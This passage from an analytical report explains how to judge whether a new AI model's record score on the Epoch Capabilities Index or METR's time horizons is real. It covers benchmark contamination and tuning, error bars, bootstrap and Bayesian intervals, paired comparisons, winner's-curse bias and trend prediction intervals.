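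Private questions offer some protection against contamination, because developers can't easily train on them. Tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the Intelligence Index in version 4.2, double the earlier share, and 45% in version 4.3. A model whose gains appear mostly on the public tests deserves more suspicion than one that gains equally on both kinds.

Developers can also tune models for the benchmarks they expect to report, even if they never train on the questions. To look for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that developers commonly report and from benchmarks that they don't. The two sets of estimates differed by 0.12 units on the original scale. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the gap equals between two and three months of progress. It also equals about 2.9 ECI points, slightly more than the usual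 margin between one record-holder and the next.

The average p-value was 0.22, so a gap this large would appear in roughly 22% of comparisons even if there were no real difference. Ho and colleagues have no clear evidence of tuning, but they haven't ruled it out. An average of p-values doesn't give an exact confidence interval, but if the 0.22 came from a single ordinary two-sided test, the 95% interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.31 units. At the upper end, tuning would be worth about 7 ECI points, or more than six months of progress.

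The test also can't show whether a particular record comes from tuning. If every developer tuned its models equally, all scores would be too high by a similar amount and the gaps between them would stay about right. A false jump appears when the new model's developer tunes it more than other developers tuned theirs. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. This could make such models look closer to the frontier than they are.

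Developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. A new model's first index score is less reliable if it is based mainly on the developer's figures.

### A short checklist

1. **Version:** Take the new score and the older ones from the same version or edition of the index, and save the whole table with its date.
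2. **Rescoring:** If the tests or graders have changed, use only models that the testers have rescored.
3. **Harness:** Compare models in the same harness, or give each the harness that suits it best.
4. **Effort:** Match the effort settings, then compare tokens and cost per task.
5. **Scoring:** Apply the same rules on partial credit, time limits and cheating to every model.
6. **Questions:** Check whether the gain also appears on private tests and on benchmarks without known faults.
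7. **Source:** Recalculate the lead without the developer's own figures where the data allow it.

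## How uncertain one model's score is

Two testers who follow the same rules can give a model different scores, because both the questions and the model's answers can vary. A test of 50 mathematics problems is a sample of all the problems its writers might have chosen, and a model may happen to be good at the ones they picked. A language model also generates words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

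The choice of benchmarks also affects a model's score on an index. In mid-September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI, 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software engineering index, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page listing the work of the researcher who leads the ECI. An index made up mostly of mathematics tests would therefore have put Astra about six points higher than one made up mostly of programming tests. The remaining source of error is the curve and other assumptions that the statistical model uses to turn benchmark results into a capability score.

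More questions, more runs and more benchmarks each reduce a different kind of error, but more data does little to correct a badly chosen formula. An analyst who sees a score of "167 ± 3" needs to know which of these errors the ± 3 covers.

### Error on a single benchmark

If a model answers 30 of 50 questions correctly, its score is 60% and the binomial standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or about 7 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%. As long as the model answers each question once, the standard error includes chance variation both in which questions were chosen and in how the model answers them.

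Repeated runs separate the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions. Suppose the model solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, which again averages 60%. On the same 50 questions, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces that variation to 1.7 points and the total standard error from 6.9 points to 4.6. Further runs help little, because the choice of questions accounts for 4.2 points, and only adding new questions can reduce that. Treating the ten runs as 500 independent answers in the binomial formula would wrongly give a standard error of 2.2 points, less than half the correct figure.

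Many tests ask several questions about the same text. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong, so five such questions hold less information than five unrelated ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for these tests:

standard error² = (sum of d² over all questions + sum of d₁ × d₂ over all pairs in the same group) / n²

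Here n is the number of questions, d is a question's result minus the average, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. A pair adds to the error if the model scored above the average on both questions or below it on both. If the 50 questions came in ten groups of five and results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow from 6.9 points to 12. Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones on popular tests.

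A confidence interval of 1.64 standard errors on either side also assumes that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large tests. In simulated tests with known success rates, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found that these intervals are too narrow when the test is small (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, 2025).

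The problem is easiest to see near the top of the scale. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the formula gives a 90% interval from 87% to 103%. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero, which implies certainty that the model never fails. Yet a model with a true success rate of 95% will get all 20 right 36% of the time. For such a model, the 90% interval covers the true rate in only about 63% of tests.

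Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, among other alternatives. For a perfect score on 20 questions, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives a 90% credible interval from 87% to 99.8%. Record-holders often score near the maximum, where the simple formula works worst.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 60% rises by 2.4 percentage points for each ECI point, so an error of 7 percentage points corresponds to about 2.9 ECI points. With ten such benchmarks, the error falls to about 0.9 ECI points. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval of 159.0 to 164.9 implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, twice that, even though some benchmarks have far more than 50 questions. So luck with questions and runs is probably not the main source of error in an ECI score.

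### Resampling the benchmarks

A bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recomputes the result, can show how much a score depends on the choice of benchmarks. For an index like the ECI it has five steps:

1. List the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives 59, with ECI scores for 264 models.
2. Draw 59 benchmarks at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it. Some come up two or three times, and about 36% don't come up at all.
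3. Fit the whole index again to the benchmarks drawn, counting one that came up twice as two benchmarks.
4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep their fixed scores, and record every model's new score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more. The middle 90% of a model's scores is its 90% confidence interval.

Most of the width of such an interval can come from one benchmark. Suppose a new model's results on four equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 158, 159, 160 and 167. Its score is their average, 161. For simplicity, the analyst keeps the benchmarks' difficulties fixed and resamples only these four, drawing four at a time with replacement. In 32% of the resamples, the benchmark that implies 167 is never drawn, and the score falls to between 158 and 160. In 5%, it is drawn three or four times, and the score rises to about 165 or higher. The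 90% interval is 158.5 to 164.8.

This interval reflects some luck with questions and runs as well as the choice of benchmarks, because that luck adds to the spread between benchmark results. But a bootstrap can't reveal an error that all the benchmarks share, such as a harness that lowers the new model's score on every test. It also can't show how the model would do on kinds of tasks that none of the 59 benchmarks cover.

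A bootstrap understates the uncertainty when a model has few results. In the example, it gives a standard error of 1.8 points, while the usual formula for the standard error of an average gives 2.0. When the bootstrap resamples all 59 benchmarks, a model with results on only four of them will have no results, and therefore no score, in about one resample in 60.

### Error bars based on the fitting loss

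Ho and colleagues published a different kind of error bar with their capability estimates. Each bar shows how far an estimate can move before the loss, which is mainly the total squared error of the fit, rises by 5%. A long bar means that quite different values would fit the data almost as well.

These bars are not confidence intervals, because the 5% has no fixed relation to the chance of covering the true value. The loss covers 1,324 scores, so if all the errors were of typical size, a 5% rise would equal the squared errors of about 66 scores. Changing one model's estimated capability raises the loss that much only if it shifts each of the model's seven or so predicted scores by about three times the typical error. A change of one standard error shifts them by only about 0.4 times the typical error. On this rough calculation, the bar would extend about eight standard errors in each direction,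 and anyone who read it as a 90% interval would dismiss many real differences between models.

The length of a model's bar also depends on other models' scores. When researchers add more of these scores, the total loss grows, so 5% of it is a larger amount. The bar can then get longer even though the evidence about that model hasn't changed.

### Epoch AI's Bayesian revision

On 4 November 2026, Álvarez and Barry switched the ECI from a frequentist method to a Bayesian one (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so it now produces credible intervals instead of confidence intervals. The new method combines prior assumptions with the data to give a posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible set of values.

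Epoch AI considers the new ranges better justified than the old ones. Unlike the old method, the new one can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. Another problem is that Ho and colleagues used least squares, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious whether the score is 50% or 98%, and whether the benchmark is reliable or erratic. The intervals are therefore likely to be too wide for some models and too narrow for others.

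#### How scores scatter around the curve

The new method needs a formula for how likely each benchmark score is, given the model's capability. Statisticians call this the likelihood. Epoch AI keeps the S-shaped curve for the expected score and uses a beta distribution, which describes random values between 0 and 1, for the scatter around it. The size of the scatter depends on the expected score:

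standard deviation = 2 × noise level × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Each benchmark has its own noise level. With a noise level of 10 percentage points, a model's score typically differs from its expected score by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, by 6 points when it is 90% and by 2 points when it is 99%.

Luck alone would produce a noise level of 10 points on a test of 25 unrelated questions, but only about 2.2 points on a test of 500. If the fitted noise level of a 500-question test were 10 points, luck with questions and runs would account for about 5% of the variance. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as differences between harnesses or models that are unusually good or bad at that kind of task. The noise level combines all these errors into one number.

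The program estimates each benchmark's noise level from how far models' scores fall from the curve, and it gives noisier benchmarks less weight. If two benchmarks have the same slope and expected score, one with a noise level of 5 points gets four times the weight of one with a noise level of 10.

#### The prior assumptions

Epoch AI gives capabilities and difficulties flat priors over a wide range, so every value in that range starts out equally likely. The priors don't depend on a model's release date, developer or training compute. If they assumed that new models would be close to the trend, they would pull a surprisingly high score back towards it and hide part of a real jump.

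The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, meaning they assume that benchmarks are similar to some degree, and the program estimates how similar from the data. Before any data come in, the typical noise level is about 10 points, and under the central assumptions nine benchmarks in ten have a noise level between about 4 and 23 points. A benchmark's estimated slope and noise level stay close to the typical values if only five models have taken it, but its scores largely determine both if a hundred have.

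#### From the posterior to a published score

With 264 models and 59 benchmarks, the program estimates 441 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty, a slope and a noise level for each benchmark. It draws 4,000 combinations of these numbers, or more if needed, and combinations that fit the scores well come up more often. Epoch AI then converts each combination to the ECI scale. A model's published ECI is its average score across the draws, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those scores.

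The models' intervals therefore include uncertainty about the benchmarks. In draws where the newest benchmarks are harder, the models that did well on them tend to score higher. If Epoch AI fixed each benchmark's difficulty at its best estimate, the intervals would leave this uncertainty out.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because the scale fixes their scores in every draw. Uncertainty about the raw gap between them widens the other models' intervals instead. An error in that gap shifts all frontier models' scores in the same direction, so it affects the difference between two of those scores less than the scores themselves.

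Epoch AI also checks whether the program has drawn enough combinations. It runs four separate series of draws and accepts the fit only if the series agree closely and together contain the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws for every number. The random error in a model's average score is then at most about a twentieth of the posterior's standard deviation. Passing these checks means the program has calculated the posterior accurately, but the formula could still be wrong.

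#### How the scores changed

The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, and Epoch AI found no notable change for any frontier model. One point is small compared with an interval about six points wide, but it is larger than Claude Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data.

GPT-6 Astra's score rose by more than the average, from 166 in mid-September to 169 in November. New benchmark results may account for part of that rise. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 leads Astra by five points using the November score, or eight using the September score.

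### Why intervals are lopsided

In Epoch AI's earlier data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, with a 90% interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval extends further above the score (4.4 points) than below it (2.5 points). One unusually good result among a few can cause this asymmetry, as in the example with four benchmarks, where the interval extended 3.8 points above the score and 2.5 below.

Saturation can have the same effect. On ARC-AGI's curve, a score of 97% implies an ECI of about 162. If luck raised the score from 95%, the true capability is 2.5 ECI points lower. If bad luck lowered it from 99%, the true capability is 5.3 ECI points higher. The upper side of the interval is longer because the curve is flatter near the top, so the same error of two percentage points corresponds to a larger difference in ECI.

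Saturation also widens the whole interval. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect with a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies 176 with an uncertainty of 4 points. The exact figures are unreliable because the assumptions behind the curves are so simple.

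Some intervals extend further below the score than above it. In Epoch AI's September data, which predate the Bayesian method, o1-mini scored 136.64, with an interval from 132.97 (3.7 points below) to 138.02 (1.4 above). One unusually poor result could explain this asymmetry.

An analyst who doubts a record should look at the lower side of the score's interval, which shows how much of the score could be good luck. The lower end of Gemini 3 Pro's interval is only 2.5 points below its score, although half the interval's width is 3.4 points. Writing the result as "154 ± 3.4" would overstate the chance that the true value is much lower and understate the chance that it is much higher.

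### METR's time horizons

METR calculates confidence intervals for its time horizons with a three-level bootstrap. Its test groups tasks into families of one or more related tasks, and a model attempts each task several times. METR draws families at random with replacement, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks in the same way.

For each resample, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for each task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. After thousands of resamples, the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the confidence interval. Drawing whole families of tasks accounts for the similarity of related tasks, as Miller's clustered errors do, and drawing attempts accounts for the variation between runs.

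METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends 7.5 hours below 16 and 39 hours above it. Some of this imbalance comes from measuring in hours, because horizons grow by doubling. But the interval is still lopsided in doublings, extending 0.9 doublings below 16 hours and 1.8 above.

The test has too few long tasks to limit the upper end of the interval. Suppose it contains 50 families, and all the long tasks that the model fails belong to two of them. About 13% of the resamples will include neither family. In those resamples the model succeeds at every long task, so the fitted curve may not cross 50% until far beyond the longest task. Only the highest 2.5% of results lie above the interval, so the resamples without those two families determine its upper end. The lower end moves less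 because the model has succeeded at many shorter tasks.

METR's full 95% interval spans 2.7 doublings. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of five ECI points per doubling, that is about 13 points, or nearly a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate. An ECI interval about six points wide is much more precise, although it is only a 90% interval.

### Errors that resampling doesn't show

The table lists which errors each method covers.

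| Method | Questions | Runs | Benchmarks | Form of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial standard error | Yes, if unrelated | Yes | No | No |
| Clustered standard error | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bootstrap over benchmarks | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| 5% loss bars of Ho and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI's credible interval | Within the noise level | Within the noise level | Yes, if errors are unrelated | No |
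| METR's three-level bootstrap | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the methods accounts for uncertainty about the form of the statistical model. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its calculation and lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, as it reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The bootstrap could not have revealed the error, because METR had analysed every resample in the same way, which raised the estimate and both ends of the interval together.

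A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or 1.6 ECI points by the rough conversion, which is small compared with Mythos Preview's interval. But this error matters more for the trend than for any single score, because it had made all the recent models look better, whereas luck tends to cancel out over many models.

The task lengths are uncertain too. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian analysis on LessWrong, treats the time people need for each task as known, which its author acknowledges makes the credible intervals too narrow. If skilled people could do all the long tasks in 20% less time than METR estimates, a horizon of 16 hours would be about 13. Resampling the same tasks would not correct this error, because their estimated lengths would stay the same.

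The same analysis claims that METR's 80% time horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. According to a reply to an earlier version of it, METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon. The 80% figure therefore depends heavily on that curve having the right shape, which is an assumption of the bootstrap.

Epoch AI's Bayesian method assumes a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) criticised this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, less than two weeks after the method came out.

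The choice of 99.9% matters because the curve is so flat near 100%. On a benchmark with a noise level of 10 points, a recorded score of 99.9% fits best with an expected score of 98.8%. If Epoch AI had used 99.99% instead, the best fit would be 99.3%. With a slope of 0.1, those two expected scores are about 5 ECI points apart.

One perfect score has little influence on a model's overall ECI if the model also has many informative results, so the effect should usually be much smaller than 5 points. It could be larger for a model with several perfect scores. If the choice also changed GPT-5's raw estimate, it would shift the scale for every model.

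The method also assumes that a model's errors on different benchmarks are unrelated once its general capability is known. Claude models tend to do better on programming than on mathematics, which suggests that this isn't quite true. Suppose a model has taken ten benchmarks, and each alone would give its ECI with a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are unrelated, the combined standard error is 1.3 points. If the benchmarks form two groups of five, such as programming and mathematics, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard error is 2.2 points, and the published interval would be much too narrow.

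To measure such errors, an analyst has to change the assumptions and refit the index. She could set perfect scores to 99% and then to 99.99%, or replace the S-shaped curve with the straight line that fitted Ho and colleagues' data about as well. If a five-point lead stays between four and six points in all these fits, the assumptions matter little. If it varies from one to seven, the choice of formula adds more uncertainty than the published interval suggests.

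## Testing the record against the previous best

GPT-6 Astra's record of 167 was two points above the 165 that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored two days earlier. If we assume for now that each score has a standard error of 1 point, the 90% intervals run from 165.4 to 168.6 for Astra and from 163.4 to 166.6 for Fable 5.1. These intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether the models are equal.

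For both models to have a true score of 166, Astra's score would have to be a point too high and Fable 5.1's a point too low. Either error is common, but both at once are less likely. If two scores have equal and independent standard errors, their 90% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.3 standard errors, but a gap of 2.3 is enough for the 90% interval of the difference to exclude zero. Intervals that don't overlap therefore point to a real difference, but there may also be one when they overlap.

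A claim that two models are equal also needs evidence. The analyst has to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say 1 point, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to test whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

### The standard error of a difference

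The uncertainty of a lead depends on the error in each score and on how far the two errors move together:

SE(difference) = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in those scores, from −1 to 1. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives z, the lead measured in standard errors.

If each score has a standard error of 1 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 and z is 1.4. The 90% interval for Astra's lead runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so Astra may be no better than Fable 5.1. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.89 and z rises to 2.2. The interval then runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is fairly clear evidence that Astra is better, although the scores and their error bars have not changed.

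However, a standard error of 1 is too low for recent ECI scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the intervals imply standard errors of about 2.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 1.8 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If Astra and Fable 5.1 have standard errors of 1.9 each, z is 0.7 if the errors are independent and 1.2 if their correlation is 0.6. The correlation would have to reach about 0.8 before the 90% interval for the difference excluded zero. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because scores reported as 167 and 165 could be anything from 1 to 3 points apart.

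The table applies the formula to some earlier records, using standard errors calculated from Epoch AI's published intervals and an assumed correlation of 0.6.

| New record | Previous best | Lead | z, independent errors | z, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
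| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The record rose 12 times between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. The 90% interval for a new record's lead over the previous best excludes zero when z, the lead divided by its standard error, is above 1.64. This happens in 2 of the 12 cases if the errors in the two scores are independent, and in 6 if their correlation is 0.6. So at least half of these records did not clearly beat the previous best, unless the errors are more strongly correlated than that.

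Comparisons with GPT-5 don't require the formula, because the scale fixes GPT-5 at 150 and, as Epoch AI notes, every other model's interval describes its position relative to the two fixed models. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, from 151.3 to 155.1, is above 150, so it clearly beat GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro's interval, from 148.9 to 152.5, includes 150, so its record may not have been an improvement on GPT-5.

### Using the same questions

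The errors in two models' scores are correlated mainly because the models take the same tests. If a mathematics test happens to contain easy problems, both models score too high and the gap between them hardly changes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the contrasting example of two students who sat exams in different years, one of whom may have done better only because that year's questions were easier.

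A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the models' results on each problem. Suppose a new model solves 280 of 400 problems and an old one solves 260, a lead of 5 percentage points. From the totals alone, the standard error of the lead is 3.3 points and z is 1.5. Now suppose the individual results show that both models solved 240 problems, both failed 100, the new model alone solved 40, and the old model alone solved 20. The lead comes entirely from the 60 problems on which the models differ. With pairing, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and z rises to 2.6. Without it, the testers would need about three times as many problems to get the same precision.

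In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller recommends a paired comparison, which compares two models' scores question by question. This removes the variation in question difficulty but not the variation between runs, so averaging repeated runs still helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Averaging repeated answers to each problem reduces it to 1 to 2 points.

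The ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark, so an analyst working from the same data can pair benchmarks but not individual questions. Suppose two models took the same four benchmarks. The new model's scores imply capabilities of 162, 170, 165 and 171, and the old model's imply 161, 167, 164 and 168, so the averages are 167 and 165. If the analyst treats the two sets of figures separately, they vary so much that the lead of 2 points has a standard error of 2.6. But the new model is ahead on every benchmark, by 1, 3, 1 and 3 points, and pairing the scores reduces the standard error of the average lead to 0.6. Even after allowing for the small number of benchmarks, the 90% interval for the lead runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

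Pairing helps less when two models have different strengths. If Claude models are relatively better at agent tasks and OpenAI's at mathematics, adding agent benchmarks to the index would raise Fable 5.1's score and lower Astra's, so part of their error would move in opposite directions. With standard errors of 1 and a correlation of −0.3, z for a two-point lead is 1.2, compared with 1.4 if the errors were independent. A comparison between two OpenAI models is therefore likely to be more precise than one between Astra and Fable 5.1.

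For the same reason, a leaderboard can't generally give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out. Ten models form 45 pairs, and each pair has its own standard error.

Pairing also doesn't correct a wrong standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If they are half what they should be, a z of 2.2 is really 1.1. An analyst can check for this by repeatedly comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If far more than one in ten of the 90% intervals exclude zero, the standard errors are too small.

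### The probability that the new model is better

With Epoch AI's Bayesian method, the analyst can answer more directly by counting the draws in which the new model is ahead. The following example uses five invented draws.

| Draw | New model | Old model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165.2 | 163.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 168.8 | 166.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 166.1 | 166.4 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 169.5 | 167.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 165.4 | 161.4 | 4.0 |

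The new model leads in four of the five draws, so the estimated probability that it is better is 80%. The analyst has to compare scores within each draw, because comparing every new score with every old one ignores the correlation between the two models' scores. The new model would then lead in 17 of 25 pairs, or 68%. Published intervals also omit this correlation because they summarise each model's scores separately.

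Without the draws, the analyst can use z to get a rough probability, provided the errors follow a normal distribution and there was no prior reason to favour either model. With standard errors of 1.9, the probability that Astra is better than Fable 5.1 is about 77% if the errors are independent and 88% if their correlation is 0.6. Astra is probably better, but later data could plausibly reverse the order. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra in November is much more secure, with probabilities of 97% and 99.8% under the same assumptions.

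The previous record-holder may not have been the best of the earlier models, so beating it is also a little easier than being the best model so far. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of one another, and any of them could have been the strongest. To allow for this, the analyst can count the draws in which the new model beats every earlier one.

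The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does something similar in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which rebuilds the index around four skills and adds groups of people as test-takers. The Lab calculates the record separately in each draw, so its forecasts include the uncertainty about which model leads. It also estimates probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95 that AI models have surpassed the human groups in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though it warns that the tests used to measure this skill reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research.

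### Why the top score tends to be too high

The calculations so far treat the two models as if they had been picked before anyone saw the scores. But a record-holder gets attention because its score is the highest, and a model is more likely to come first when chance has raised its score.

The top score among several equally good models has the same upward bias as the top score among several effort settings. With five models and independent standard errors of 1 point, the top score is again expected to exceed the models' true score by about 1.2 points, and with ten models by about 1.5. With standard errors of 1.9 points, which are closer to those of recent ECI leaders, these figures rise to 2.2 and 2.9. The median margin between successive ECI records is also 2.2 points, so luck among five equally good models could raise the top score by as much as a typical record does.

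In practice the effect on a lead is smaller. An error that raises all the scores together doesn't help any model come first, so if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expected excess for five models falls from 2.2 points to 1.4. The previous record-holder was probably lucky too, so part of the excess cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. Among five equally good models with independent errors of 1.9 points, the winner leads the runner-up by about 1.3 points on average. When models differ in ability by much more than the errors, the best one usually comes first even without a lucky error.

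Models with imprecise scores need more care because chance can raise their scores more. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025 when the best score was 150, has an ECI of 143.8 in Epoch AI's data, but its 90% interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. If an analyst took the highest score from each resample of the data, Qwen3-Max would hold the record in some of them, mostly because its score is so uncertain. The four-axis index therefore limits its record line to models whose abilities it can estimate well, plus frontier releases that its makers add by hand.

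An analyst can remove much of this bias by choosing the winner on one set of data and measuring its lead on another. For example, she could find the top model using half of the benchmarks and calculate its lead on the other half. Luck on the first half then has no effect on the measured lead, although both estimates are less precise because each uses fewer benchmarks.

### Several settings and private variants

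When a model has several effort settings, Epoch AI takes its best result on each benchmark, according to the four-axis index. This can add more bias than using the single setting with the highest average. Suppose a model is equally good at five effort settings and takes ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, scoring around 50% with a run-to-run error of 3 percentage points. Choosing the setting with the highest average would raise its estimated capability by about 0.4 ECI points, because luck on the ten benchmarks partly cancels. Choosing the best setting separately for each benchmark would raise it by about 1.4 points, because the luckiest of five results is kept every time.

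In practice, settings differ in ability, so the best result often comes from a setting that really is better, and the bias from picking the highest score is smaller than it would be if all settings were equally able. This bias affects a comparison mainly when one model was tested with more settings than the other.

Developers can also choose among several versions of a model before release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that the voting site Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries during the period studied. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On Arena's scale, that increase implies that a model would win 64% of votes against an opponent that is actually its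 equal. The researchers also entered multiple variants on the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the variants were identical or nearly identical.

Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption of Arena's statistical model, which treats the published results as an unbiased sample. They are right, but the 100 points are not a good estimate of how much luck inflates a rating. If ten variants are equally good, the highest of their ratings will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. For luck alone to produce an average gain of 100 points, each rating would need a standard error of about 65, which corresponds to only about 30 votes per variant. With 1,000 votes each, the standard error is about 11 points and the expected gain from luck is about 17. Most of a 100-point gain would then have to come from real differences in how much voters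 like the variants.

Whether private testing is unfair depends partly on how much of the released model's rating comes from luck. A company that tries ten variants and releases the one people prefer is doing ordinary product testing, and if the preference is real, the model deserves its high rating. But any part of the rating that comes from luck is undeserved, and competitors who had fewer chances to test are still at a disadvantage. Arena could remove the luck by discarding the votes a company used to choose its model and rating the released model on new ones, but it would need a separate rule to give companies equal access to private testing.

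On the ECI, the benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself can serve the same purpose as new votes. They work best when the questions are private, because a developer can test every candidate model on public questions before choosing which to release.

### What a clear win means

With enough shared questions and careful testing, even a small improvement can be detected reliably. If the standard error of the difference fell to 0.2 points, a half-point lead would have a z of 2.5. That would be good evidence that the new model is better, but half a point is only about two weeks of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

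A record can also beat the previous best by a large margin without being a step change. GPT-5.5 Pro is almost certainly better than GPT-5, because the low end of its interval is nine points above GPT-5's score of 150. Its 11.7-point lead is nearly twice the largest margin between successive reasoning-model records. But OpenAI released it eight and a half months after GPT-5, and steady progress at 14 points a year would have raised the best score by about 10 points in that time.

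## Testing the record against the trend

Steady progress does not explain about 1.7 points of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5. Those points could be part of a level jump or ordinary scatter. To judge this, an analyst uses the earlier records to calculate a prediction interval for the score on GPT-5.5 Pro's release date, then checks whether the actual score falls inside it.

### The procedure

1. Choose the series of models, the start date and the shape of the trend before looking at the new score.
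2. Fit the trend line to the earlier records only.
3. Extend the line to the new model's release date and calculate the prediction interval there.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one, then divide this excess by the line's rise per month to get the months ahead of trend.

Every choice in step 1 changes the trend line, so an analyst who already knows the new score may unintentionally choose the line that makes that score look most remarkable.

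The trend can reasonably be fitted to any of several series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four: the models that beat every earlier release, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and daily values read from straight lines joining successive records. Joining the records prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress. But daily values repeat the same information. The year and a half from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro contains about 540 days and only 11 records, so a formula that counted 540 independent observations would make the position of the trend line look almost certain.

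### GPT-5.5 Pro as an example

This worked example is original to this report, but it uses scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The series contains the 11 records from o1-mini (12 September 2024) to GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026). It starts with o1-mini because that was one of the first reasoning models, and the frontier has risen faster since they appeared.

The least-squares line through these records rises 13.4 points a year and reaches 159.4 on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The records scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.07 points. The prediction interval extends this far on either side of the line:

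half-width = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (d − m)² / S)

Here s is the scatter, n is the number of records, d is the new release date, m is the average date of the earlier records, and S is the sum of those dates' squared distances from m. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution because the scatter is estimated from few points. For 11 records, t is 1.83 for a 90% interval and 2.26 for a 95% interval.

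Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as the date gets further from the middle of the series. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the 90% half-width is 1.83 × 1.07 × √(1 + 0.09 + 0.25), or 2.3 points.

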